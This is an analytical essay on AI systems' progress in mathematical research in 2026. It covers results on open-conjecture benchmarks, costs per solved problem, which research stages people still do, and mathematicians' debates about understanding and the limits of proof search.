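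Some of these counterexamples exploit careless wording. One model's counterexample to a conjecture in number theory was the trivial group, which has a single element. Its counterexample to another conjecture was a graph with one vertex, which its answer called a "literal counterexample". Authors often exclude such degenerate cases implicitly, or through an assumption stated pages earlier. The models seem to have detected this, because their answers often suggested amendments that would rescue the conjecture. Authors may welcome the correction, but it doesn't answer the question they meant to ask.

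Many of the proofs also contained less new mathematics than their number suggests. Some conjectures had already been settled in a later version of the paper they came from or in a newer paper by someone else. The researchers found nine proofs of such conjectures, three of which included an independent argument. Other proofs followed almost immediately from published theorems.

The third pass covered only the conjectures left unresolved by the first two. The model rated five of its six counterexamples from this pass as nontrivial modifications. Seven of its 11 proofs built on earlier failed attempts, so those attempts had contained something useful. Failed attempts typically contained five to eight lemmas or theorems with proofs and read as though a solution was close, but neither their length nor the number of these claims predicted whether the next pass would succeed.

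None of the counterexamples reached the top of the scale. A language model assigned the ratings, so they are only a rough guide, but they match what the researchers saw when they read the answers themselves.

The sample is drawn at random from what mathematicians write down as conjectures. They pose some of these after years of failure and others as an aside, without having tried to prove them. This shows in the share of counterexamples, which make up 56% of the proposed solutions here, compared with 21% of the results in OpenAI's October release. One would expect this difference if the October problems were better known, because someone would already have tried the obvious counterexamples.

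### Conjectures about whole numbers

Adamczewski's OEIS Open uses Lean instead of a model to check proofs. It contains 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public database of sequences such as the primes. For each one, a model must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, so it can still solve the problem if the conjecture is false.

With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147, or 30%. GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Adamczewski also ran models on a random subset of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200, and their scores ranged from 29% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 44% for Claude Fable 5.

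The success rate rose by about ten percentage points each time the budget grew tenfold, with no clear sign of levelling off at $200 per conjecture. If that trend continued, the rate would reach 54% with a budget of up to $2,000 per conjecture and 64% with up to $20,000. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers did not raise the success rate, and neither did a more elaborate agent with subagents and a permanent memory.

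As with OpenAI's release, the cost per success looks much lower when failures are left out. The conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 settled cost an average of $10 each. Most of the 345 failed attempts reached their $50 limit. Counting all of them at $50 raises the cost to about $127 per settled conjecture.

The main weakness of OEIS Open as a measure of mathematical research is the conjectures it uses. The developers of AlphaProof Nexus, who first assembled them, started with 2,649 and asked a Gemini model to select 500 that were interesting but not famous and looked like good candidates for automated proof. That instruction probably raised the success rate. Zhi-Wei Sun, who has published many conjectures, proposed 37% of the set, and 47% of the conjectures concern sequences whose database entries list no references. Most have probably never received much attention.

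Some of the Lean statements may also be mistranslations. People had reviewed all 44 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus settled and found no translation errors, but Adamczewski did not repeat this review for the rest. A mistranslated statement is often easier to settle than the correct one, so errors would tend to inflate the score.

### Open problems that mathematicians care about

Epoch AI has built two tests from more important problems. FrontierMath Open Problems contains 50 unsolved problems from working mathematicians. Solving each one requires finding a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, and a program checks whether a proposed object works. Experts therefore don't have to read long proofs, but this approach has several drawbacks, which Adamczewski describes.

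Most research problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so they don't fit the format. The checking programs take a lot of work to write and can be wrong. In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. A problem also can't be solved within the test if the object it asks for doesn't exist. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable for this reason, so even a perfect system would solve only 30 to 45 of the 50. A score out of 50 therefore can't be read as the share of the solvable problems that a system solved.

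*FrontierMath Erdős* avoids the last difficulty by accepting Lean proofs and disproofs. Bloom chose the 68 unsolved Erdős problems he considered the most interesting and difficult, about a tenth of those that remained. Five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). The other four models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) solved none.

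Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, often with more money and a different setup. It eventually solved five problems, or 7%.

| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

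The model solved problems 74 and 126 every time, but problems 548 and 571 only once in three attempts, so a single attempt can miss problems that a model is able to solve. Repeated attempts don't always help, since all 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or $44,000 for each problem solved, although no successful attempt cost more than $1,384.

The 3% figure may understate what AI could do with important Erdős problems, for two reasons. Bloom could choose only from problems still unsolved in August, which excluded those AI had already solved, and the figure leaves out the results of the additional attempts. If we include those results and the three to five solved problems of similar quality that he mentioned, AI had solved between 11% and 14% of the enlarged set by September. This is a rough estimate, but it is probably closer to what a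 mathematician would mean by AI's record on these problems.

The other reason is that a model has to formalize its proof as well as find it. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, but a Lean version that derived a deep background theorem from first principles took 1.2 million lines. A model that found such an argument during the test could easily run out of money before Lean accepted it.

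### Why the rates differ so much

The table compares the main results. It uses the looser of the two main definitions for OpenAI's release and counts the accepted solutions for OpenConjecture.

| Problems | Date (2026) | Who chose them | Who judged | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, second batch (10) | June | Contributors who had proofs | Expert referees | At least 70%, four systems combined |
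| OpenConjecture (200) | June snapshot | Random draw | The same model | 52% |
| OEIS Open, subset (100) | Summer | A model, then random draw | Lean | 44% at up to $200 each |
| OEIS Open, full set (492) | Summer | A model | Lean | 30% at up to $50 each |
| OpenAI's release (about 4,000) | October | OpenAI | OpenAI, partly Lean | 9% |
| FrontierMath Erdős (68) | September | Bloom | Lean | 3% at up to $300 each |

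Most of these rows differ in several ways, so it's hard to say what causes the gap between any two of them. But some models were tested on more than one problem set. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed solutions to 41% of the OpenConjecture sample in its first pass and settled 43% of the OEIS Open subset, but solved none of Bloom's 68 Erdős problems. Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of the OEIS subset and also solved none of Bloom's problems. For both models, the Erdős test allowed more money per problem than the OEIS test, and both tests required Lean proofs. If the true success rates were near 40%, 68 failures in a row would be practically impossible. The difference must come mostly from the problems, including how hard their solutions are to write in Lean.

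The people who choose the problems largely determine that difficulty. The developers who assembled the OEIS conjectures asked for promising candidates, which raises the success rate. Bloom chose the unsolved problems he thought mattered most, after AI had already solved some of the easier ones, which lowers the rate. The contributors to First Proof could offer only problems that someone had solved. Drawing problems at random removes the tester's preferences, but the sample still reflects those of the mathematicians who decided what to publish as a conjecture.

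Wrong or incomplete statements mostly raise the success rate, because a model can settle them without solving the intended problem. The effect is probably largest in OpenConjecture, whose conjectures rely on context scattered through a paper. It should be smaller in OEIS Open, where most statements involve only whole numbers and simple operations. Epoch took 50 of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős from the public *Formal Conjectures* collection and had AI formalize the other 18, which are fairly simple and passed an initial review.

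The judges also make different kinds of mistakes. Lean rejects every invalid proof, but it gives no credit for a correct idea that the model failed to formalize, so success rates based on Lean tend to understate mathematical ability. A model reviewer doesn't need formalized proofs but misses some errors, so success rates based on its reviews are more likely to be too high. Expert referees can judge an argument written in ordinary language and also notice when it fails to credit earlier work or answers only a trivial reading of the question. Because these referees are scarce, the only test here that relied on them had ten problems.

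None of these rates can be compared with a human one, because mathematicians don't publish their failures either, though many spend months on a problem before giving up. A human success rate of 6% on 4,000 well-known open problems might be excellent, but people can't make 4,000 attempts in a short time. At $100 to $1,000 each, OpenAI's attempts would have cost $0.4 million to $4 million in total and produced about 234 full solutions, so even a system that fails 94% of the time can add a lot of new mathematics.

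## Which parts of mathematical research do people still do?

In late 2026 people still pose most conjectures, write most definitions, decide which results matter and do most of the explaining. AI systems find proofs, and in doing so they have become good at applying ideas from one field to another. The evidence about AI's abilities is strong for proofs and much weaker for the other stages. Where AI has achieved little, the task may be beyond it, but it may also be that few people have asked AI to try or that nobody has measured the results.

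| Stage | What AI had done by early December 2026 | What people still did | Evidence about AI's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving | Settled famous problems, some with no human ideas | Chose problems, guided some of the proofs | Strong: Lean proofs, tests that count failures |
| Connecting fields | Found unexpected links while proving things | Suggested some of the links | Good: several well-documented proofs |
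| Posing conjectures | Helped to formulate problems in about 1% of papers | Posed most conjectures | Weak: authors' statements, no test of quality |
| Making definitions and theories | Wrote a unifying definition after a human hint | Built nearly all theories | Very weak: one detailed case |
| Judging importance | Ranked open problems | Decided what to study, publish and teach | Very weak: no agreed test |
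| Explaining | Drafted papers and guides | Rewrote unclear papers, extracted general methods | Weak: individual experts' reports |

### Which problems suit language models

In August 2026 the most famous problems that AI had settled were nearly all examples or counterexamples, such as the unit distance and Jacobian results. But models had also proved hard general statements, and Gowers (2026) argues in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that the two kinds of result are difficult to separate. For both reasons, he rejects the conclusion that language models are good at counterexamples and bad at proofs. Vinogradov's theorem, for instance, states that there is a number beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes. Logically, this is a claim that something exists, but nobody would call its proof an example. Proving a general statement also involves a lot of searching, such as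 for an intermediate property that follows from the assumptions and leads to the conclusion.

Gowers's own explanation is that language models know a great deal of mathematics and work fast. They will probably find a solution if a fairly standard argument works, and they can keep going after many failures. This suits them to problems best solved by trying many ideas, none of them especially new, until one succeeds. Experts' reactions fit this account, since many were amazed at first, then realised that a good specialist with the right small hint could have found the same solution. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) takes a similar view, sorting AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

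Gowers lists eight ways to search for an example. He expects four to suit a language model: trying the standard examples, picking an object at random, showing that almost every object works, and building an object piece by piece so that each piece meets one more condition. Three others depend more on judging whether the search is getting anywhere:

- Leave the object unspecified and work out which properties it needs.
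- Try to prove that no such object exists, and study where the attempt breaks down.
- Start with a guess that fails, diagnose the fault and correct it.

People may have an edge here because experienced mathematicians can often tell early that an approach is hopeless. Gowers calls this having a "nose", and it matters most when a solution takes many steps. If each of ten steps offers 20 plausible moves, there are about 10 trillion routes. Someone who rules out all but three moves at each step has only 59,049 left.

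In August, ChatGPT didn't yet seem to Gowers to have a good sense of which approaches were worth pursuing. Its ideas often sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. It would also report that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, but after five such reductions there was still no obvious progress. The failed attempts in OpenConjecture had a similar fault. Gowers suggests that this is because models learn from finished proofs, which leave out the dead ends, and because a fast system with wide knowledge has less need to avoid them. He thinks the gap will probably close quite soon.

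The autumn's results have already changed part of this account. Counterexamples were a minority of the results in OpenAI's October release, and the Riemann hypothesis is a general statement. But wide knowledge and long searches could still explain much of the success. Pharos's new proof in geometry used very few of the facts the system had established. This suggests a search with little pruning, although nobody has counted how many facts people prove and discard.

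Some proofs fit the account less well. In spring 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196 with a strategy that surprised specialists, Nature (2026) reports. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 60 years, starting from Erdős's own framing in terms of probability. ChatGPT took a different route and proved it in less than a page, according to Physics World. In May, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro improved a bound in number theory for Gowers in under two hours, without any mathematical help from him. A junior researcher involved called the key idea "completely original", according to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*.

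Originality is hard to confirm, because an idea that looks new may come from a paper the experts haven't read. Gowers proposes testing weaker models that have seen less of the literature. He would also accept, as evidence of originality, a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a certain high-dimensional grid with no three in a line. That proof's method was unlike anything he had thought of trying, and mathematicians learned a great deal from it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be of this kind, but nobody can judge that while its hardest step can be read only in Lean.

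### Connecting fields

Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos under the name 3Blue1Brown, explained in a July interview why language models should be good at linking distant subjects (Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*). The number theorist Hugh Montgomery once found a formula for how the zeros of the zeta function are spaced. He happened to mention it to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recognised it from random matrices, which physicists use to study the energy levels of atomic nuclei. A model trained on both subjects doesn't need a chance conversation to connect them.

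Several of the year's proofs connect separate areas of mathematics. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture used algebraic number theory to answer a question about points on a plane, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis applied theta lifts to the primes. Language models may favor such connections as well as being good at them. Collas cites a comparison in which the models' ideas clustered around connections between topics and covered a narrower range than the ideas in human papers.

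AI's narrower range of approaches matters because mathematics benefits from people who think differently. In early 2026, Daniel Litt argued in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that he can prove theorems that better mathematicians haven't, simply because his approach is different. At the time, only three or four models could solve research problems reasonably well, and their approaches were much more alike than those of human mathematicians.

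People also still suggest links themselves, as Alpöge did for the Riemann hypothesis before Claude took the idea further. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) hopes that AI will let more mathematicians work this way. Knowing some geometry has helped him a lot as a number theorist, but he thinks it is hard for anyone to be expert enough in both fields to pursue a crazy idea that combines them.

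### Posing conjectures

Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, describes an October talk in which Sanderson considers AI as a proof machine, a conjecture machine and a theory machine. Roughly, a proof machine settles statements it is given, a conjecture machine proposes statements worth settling, and a theory machine supplies the concepts needed to state them. The order matches a saying Sanderson quotes in the July interview, that good mathematicians prove theorems, great ones come up with conjectures and the greatest come up with definitions.

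AI systems already pose conjectures in a small way. Each fact Danus established began as a statement that an agent selected as worth proving, and the models in OpenConjecture often suggested how to repair a conjecture they had refuted. It is harder to pose a conjecture that people want to work on for its own sake.

In an early success in 2021, researchers trained neural networks on mathematical data and examined which inputs mattered most to the predictions. Liu describes how this guided mathematicians to a new theorem about knots. The network detected a pattern, but people turned it into a precise statement and proved it.

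Mathematicians now sometimes use AI to formulate problems, according to disclosures in their papers. In the data behind *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, the share of papers reporting this rose from 0.13% in March to 1.0% in August. The share reporting help with constructing a proof rose from 0.95% to 9.9%, making it about ten times as common in August. It is unclear from the 45 August papers reporting help with formulating problems whether the AI proposed the problem or tidied up its wording, and nobody has rated the problems.

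The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying in August that the company's model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics" or posing interesting new conjectures. This is credible because he had an incentive to overstate what the model could do. But he was describing what the model had done, and companies mostly give their models problems that people have already posed. As Sanderson points out, announcing that a model had come up with a really good conjecture would not make headlines the way solving a famous problem does.

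He doubts that there will ever be a satisfactory benchmark for conjectures, because a benchmark needs a clear goal and the quality of a conjecture is a matter of opinion. This also makes it harder to train models to produce good conjectures, since current methods reward answers that a program can check. Sanderson expects the evidence to come from mathematicians who say that a model helped them decide what to work on. Such testimony is useful but hard to generalise. Pixton (2026), in *Large Language Models in Math*, warns that his own assessment is probably idiosyncratic, because people work in different ways on different types of problem.

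It is hard to find well-documented cases of a language model posing a conjecture that other mathematicians took up. This scarcity is weak evidence that models cannot do it, because few people have asked them for such conjectures, and any posed in the summer of 2026 have had only a few months to attract interest.

### Making definitions and theories

One of Liu's case studies shows how an AI system can solve a problem without developing the theory around it. It concerns matroids, which are abstract versions of independence in algebra and in networks. Every matroid has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, and one conjecture was that all its zeros are real. A weaker one was that the polynomial's coefficients are log-concave, meaning that the square of each is at least the product of its two neighbours.

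Rethlas was given the definition and told to prove or disprove the first conjecture, and it found a counterexample in just under five hours. Mathematicians then turned the construction into a general method, gave it a geometric interpretation and used it to find a polynomial whose coefficients fall and then rise again, which refutes both conjectures. Liu sees this as evidence that understanding still needs human experts, because Rethlas neither generalised its construction nor connected it to the second conjecture. But nobody had asked it to do either. Testing whether it can would require giving it the counterexample and asking what else follows.

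In another case, people did ask for a theory. Alec Shelley and Henry Bosch had related results on two problems, one about networks of geodesics (the straightest possible paths in a space) and one about colliding particles. Bosch suggested that both might fit a common framework. Given that suggestion, Pharos took 30 to 60 minutes to write a manuscript that unified them under one definition, using the mathematics of classical mechanics. Claude Fable 5.1 on its own had failed to find a common framework.

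The framework also helped with calculations. Both problems involve a quantity that can grow exponentially, and the best possible base of that growth was known to lie between about 1.26 and 8. Pharos narrowed the range to between about 1.32 and 3.98, although the new lower bound applies to a relaxed version of the problem. So an AI system can write a useful definition. But a person had the idea that a common definition might exist, and it is too early to know whether anyone else will use the definition.

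The history of group theory shows how long that can take. A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries that one can combine and undo. In the eighteenth century Joseph-Louis Lagrange wanted to know why formulas exist for solving equations of degree three and four. He noticed that the expression (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) takes only three different values across all 24 orderings of the four letters, and that this is related to reducing an equation of degree four to one of degree three. Using the same method for degree five would require a suitable expression in five letters with at most four values, and there didn't seem to be one.

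Niels Henrik Abel later proved that no general formula exists for degree five. Évariste Galois, working on the same question, saw that the symmetries were worth studying for themselves, but the academy in Paris rejected his papers, which were incomplete and hard to follow. By Sanderson's account, mathematicians took about a century from Lagrange's first insight to settle on the idea and agree that it was good. A panel of experts judging AI definitions today might also reject a good one. So nobody has measured AI's ability at the most ambitious part of research, and it may be decades before anyone can.

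Sanderson suggested an indirect test in July. Before anyone could prove Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians had to build two large theories, of elliptic curves and of modular forms, and then find the connection between them. He said that if AI had to build a new theory of that size to prove the Riemann hypothesis, that would show a different kind of intelligence. The November proof draws on a lot of existing number theory, so it seems to have relied mostly on theories that already existed.

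Progress has also been slower in an area where theory is central. Calegari writes that the October release "made barely a dent" on the general problems of the Langlands program, a large set of related conjectures connecting number theory with the study of symmetry. We don't know how many of the 4,000 problems came from that program, which makes this weaker evidence of a limit.

Collas argued in August that no AI system yet decides which definitions are worth making, but concedes that nothing we know of prevents a system from proposing its own.

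### Judging importance

AI systems can rank problems by importance, and OpenAI used such a ranking in October, but it is much less clear what the ranking measures. Calegari has wanted to understand the number ζ(3) = 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … since he was 15. In the 1970s Roger Apéry proved that it is irrational, meaning it can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers, so a list of open problems would no longer include that question. Calegari considers the irrationality a mere shadow of the interesting problem, and the proof has inspired him for over 30 years because it suggests a connection that nobody has yet worked out.

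Collas argues that a program trained to recognise good mathematics can learn only from past judgements, whereas mathematicians value ideas that others can build on, and nobody knows which those are when the ranking is made. But human judges face the same problem. In 1831, for example, the French Academy of Sciences rejected a paper by Galois that later became the basis of Galois theory. Collas's argument is therefore a reason to distrust all early rankings, but it doesn't show that people are better at them.

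People have a role in choosing what to study that doesn't depend on being better at it than AI. Mathematicians study what they find important, and their interest can fade after a famous result even when good questions remain. Calegari's example is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite groups. Daniel Gorenstein announced its completion in 1983, about two decades before other mathematicians filled the last gap. Many people then moved on to other subjects, even though John Conway's favourite question is still open: why does the largest exceptional group exist at all?

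Some fields may now face this all at once. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist who studies probability, wrote that the October release included claimed solutions to every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. Calegari advises looking for new questions in such fields and hiring people who do. An AI system could suggest questions, but mathematicians would still have to decide which ones to spend time on.

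### Explaining

Calegari found "tremendous ideas" in OpenAI's October papers but called them "atrociously written", with poor attribution of earlier work. According to Torres, by 24 October mathematicians had a public repository for annotating and revising the papers together. Liu reports similar problems with papers by Danus, which skip too many steps and use unfamiliar notation. AI can also help with revision. Shelley and Bosch spent several days with Claude Fable simplifying and clarifying Pharos's proof before posting it.

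Most of these complaints concern papers that AI systems wrote after searching for a proof, so they don't test how well AI can explain when explaining is the goal. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes what such a test would look for by distinguishing a proof from a *motivated explanation*, which answers "how would you think of that?" A motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves, even if a proof would begin with that definition. It may also start with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong and then fix it, which a proof can't do because every line has to be correct.

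Sanderson accepts that no software will ever check explanations the way Lean checks proofs, but he suggests a practical test: for each new idea, ask whether the reader can see where it came from. Readers could apply this test to human and AI explanations of the same theorem without knowing which was which. The comparison would take little effort and would be better evidence of AI's ability than complaints about the October papers.

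Mathematicians have had little incentive to write exposition either. Gowers spent around half his working time for about five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a large guide to the subject, and has said his Fields Medal made him feel freer to take on such projects. Yet AI developers seem to need good exposition too. Collas relays practitioners' reports that training on published papers and online forums gave disappointing results, so companies paid mathematicians to write new material.

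### Does Thurston's argument describe a limit on AI?

Thurston argued that the right question about mathematicians is how they "advance human understanding of mathematics". If that is the aim, a proof that nobody understands has not yet achieved it. In September, 25 Fields medallists took a similar position in a declaration that Tao signed and published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within about a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

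The argument is consistent with AI being capable of every stage of research. An AI system that posed excellent conjectures and explained them beautifully would greatly advance human understanding. People must do only the understanding themselves, and since that is true by the definition of "human understanding", the argument in this form is a choice about what to count.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who want above all to solve problems and see understanding as a means to those who want to understand and see problems as a means. He thinks it has been good for mathematics to have both. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts in *Proofs and Prompts* that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. The proof of the classification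 of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb.

The declaration also claims that people learn by attempting problems themselves, and Gowers agrees. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by taking differences between successive cubes. The cubes 0, 1, 8, 27, 64 have differences 1, 7, 19, 37, whose differences are 6, 12, 18, and the differences after that are always 6. He found that repeating this with *n*th powers always ends in a constant, *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. This didn't help him prove the theorem, but he understood the topic much better when he met it again later in his education. If people stop attempting problems because AI can solve them, they may lose this kind of learning, however good the AI is.

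Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want the profession to centre on deep understanding, judgment, vision and communication. Only understanding belongs to people by definition, and only if it means human understanding. Nobody has properly tested whether AI could provide the judgment, vision and communication.

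## Is automated proving likely to keep improving?

Automated proving will probably keep improving for at least the next year or two. AI systems solved harder problems in the autumn of 2026 than in the summer, the cost of a given result keeps falling, and none of the obstacles that sceptics named in 2025 has stopped progress yet. Nobody has good grounds for forecasting much further ahead. Forecasts for 2026 from mathematicians, expert panels and prediction markets were all wrong, mostly because they predicted too little progress.

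### Benchmark scores

FrontierMath is a collection of problems that professional mathematicians wrote to test AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a model reasons, optionally runs Python programs, and submits a short program that outputs its answer, often a whole number or a formula. The hardest problems would take a specialist several days.

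| Date | Best model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (launch) | o4-mini | 6.25% (3 of 48) |
| Later in 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% (6 of 48) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (40 of 41) |

Manifold's prediction market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the launch score, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives GPT-5 Pro's score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last score to 98%.

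The latest score comes from a corrected test. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. Before these changes, a model could lose a point for a right answer, and one that made no mistakes might have scored only about 62%. The early scores may be slightly low, but the errors can't account for a rise of 91 points.

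OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, so its model might have learned some of the answers. But GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem. Epoch had held back 20 problems from OpenAI, and even if all seven removed problems were among them, the model solved at least 12 of the remaining 13.

The best models now solve almost every problem in Tier 4, so a far more capable model could solve only one more, a gain of 2.4 points. The test can still show weaker models catching up, but not how far ahead the leader is. It is also a poor measure of research ability, since all its problems have known answers and none requires a written proof.

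One response is to combine many tests on a single scale, so that new tests can replace saturated ones. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of such an index in September. The index is useful for comparing models, but a point on it doesn't correspond to any particular amount of mathematics.

Another response is to test models on problems that nobody has solved. On the 68 Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom selected, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% in September, while four other models scored zero. By 29 October, according to *FrontierMath Erdős*, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 (25%), many of them in OpenAI's October release. The 25% isn't comparable to the 3%, because it includes anyone's solutions, whatever they cost. But all 68 problems were hard and still open in August, so solving a quarter of them in about two months is stronger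 evidence of progress than the Tier 4 score.

Tests of open problems become less useful in a different way. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training, so Epoch can compare those models only on the problems that are still unsolved. These will tend to be harder, so a low score on them won't mean that progress has stopped.

Epoch AI writes in *About FrontierMath* that solving every problem in its other collection of open problems would put AI at or beyond the research frontier in many areas, but only "for a certain type of question". As of August, AI had solved none of the problems in that collection's two hardest categories, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

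### Cost and computing power

The newest models often cost more to run, but reaching any given score is getting cheaper. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but matched Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index of AI ability at about 40% of the cost per task.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate covers AI in general, and proving may not follow the same trend. If it did, then a year later the most expensive successful attempt on Bloom's problems would cost about $106 instead of $1,384, well under the test's $300 limit.

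Computing power is also growing, though more slowly than before. The AI chips sold each quarter have about 2.5 times the total computing power of those sold a year earlier, compared with roughly six times in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). Mathematics competes with every other use of those chips, but famous proofs are good publicity, and companies have been willing to pay for them.

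### What drives the progress

Automated proving is improving mainly through training on problems whose answers a program can check. In July 2025 Daniel Litt thought it obvious that there was no clear prospect of AI proving the Riemann hypothesis soon. Willison (2025) quotes Litt's list of likely obstacles to high-quality research by AI: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data.

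In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* (August 2026), Litt explained what he had got wrong. The models gained some of the missing abilities more easily than he expected, and they turned out not to need others. He thinks they still lack many human skills but make up for this with superhuman strengths such as wide knowledge. If so, the fact that models can't do something mathematicians can is weak evidence that progress will stop.

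More computation per problem also helps, but it quickly becomes expensive. In OEIS Open, the test based on integer sequences, the success rate was 44% at $200 per conjecture. Reaching 100% would cost around $80 million per conjecture if the trend held, so models or methods have to improve as well.

Better software around the model is one such improvement. Liu compares several agents with the models they run on. Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, solved the problem about algebraic groups in 44 minutes, while GPT-5.5 Pro on its own gave a wrong proof. Pharos, using GPT-6 Astra, found a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known theorem in geometry, while GPT-6 Astra on its own could not, even with an expert's guidance. But Liu helped build these agents and chose the examples, and in OEIS Open a more elaborate agent made no difference. Good software probably matters most on long problems, where a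 model working alone loses track.

Formal provers also benefit from larger libraries. Eureka did much worse on problems about objects missing from Mathlib, and there will be fewer such problems as people and AI systems add definitions to it.

Finally, each new proof can supply a method for the next one. The Decoder reports that a week after OpenAI published its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis developed from an argument that OpenAI had released six weeks earlier.

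### What could slow it down

A shortage of problems at the right level could slow training. A model learns from a problem when some of its attempts succeed and others fail. If every attempt succeeds, the model has little left to learn. If one attempt in a million would succeed and the model makes a thousand, the chance of any success is about 0.1%, so there is usually nothing to reinforce. Olympiad problems are now too easy for the best models, and many famous conjectures are too hard. AlphaProof got around this by generating easier variants of a hard problem, but it isn't clear how well that works for research that needs a new theory.

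Long proofs are a problem mainly when a system can't recognise partial progress. Suppose a proof has three steps, each with 1,000 options. A system that can check each step separately needs at most 3,000 tries, but one that can check only the finished proof may need a billion. The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines, so length alone did not prevent it from being found, but a proof of the same length with no recognisable milestones might be out of reach.

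Proving could also improve while the rest of research doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything with a definite test. That excludes definitions and conjectures, because no program can check their quality. Litt told Be Giant in August that the models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do".

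Cost and restrictions on release affect who can use the best systems. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports a large gap between public and in-house systems in February, in the first round of First Proof, the test made of research lemmas. The best public models solved two of the ten problems in the organisers' own trials, and outside groups that built scaffolds around such models added one more. Systems inside OpenAI and Google solved about eight between them.

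In June, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three harnesses solved at least seven of ten new problems. The two sets of problems may differ in difficulty, but the results suggest that outsiders can catch up with the companies' earlier systems within months. Etingof and Gerovitch expect high costs, limited access and institutional inertia to delay the effect on mathematicians, but these would slow the technology's spread more than its improvement.

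### What logic rules out

Two results from mathematical logic limit every method of finding proofs. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no algorithm can decide every mathematical statement. For statements about whole numbers, the argument runs like this:

1. Suppose that a program D could tell whether any such statement is true.
2. One can encode a computer program as a number and turn "this program eventually stops" into a statement about whole numbers. D could therefore tell whether any program stops.
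3. Now write a program that runs D on the question of whether this very program stops, and then does the opposite. If the answer is yes, it runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops.
4. Either answer is wrong, so D can't exist.

A computer can still search for proofs by checking every string of symbols in order of length, and if a statement has a proof, the search will eventually find it. But the search never ends if the statement has neither a proof nor a disproof. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that such statements exist in any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. The continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, is one example under the standard axioms of mathematics.

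People face the same limit. Any proof that a mathematician writes from the standard axioms is a finite string of symbols, so the computer's search would reach it too. Mathematicians and programs can both adopt new axioms. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human insight goes beyond any algorithm. His argument requires mathematicians to know that their own reasoning is consistent, and many logicians reject that step.

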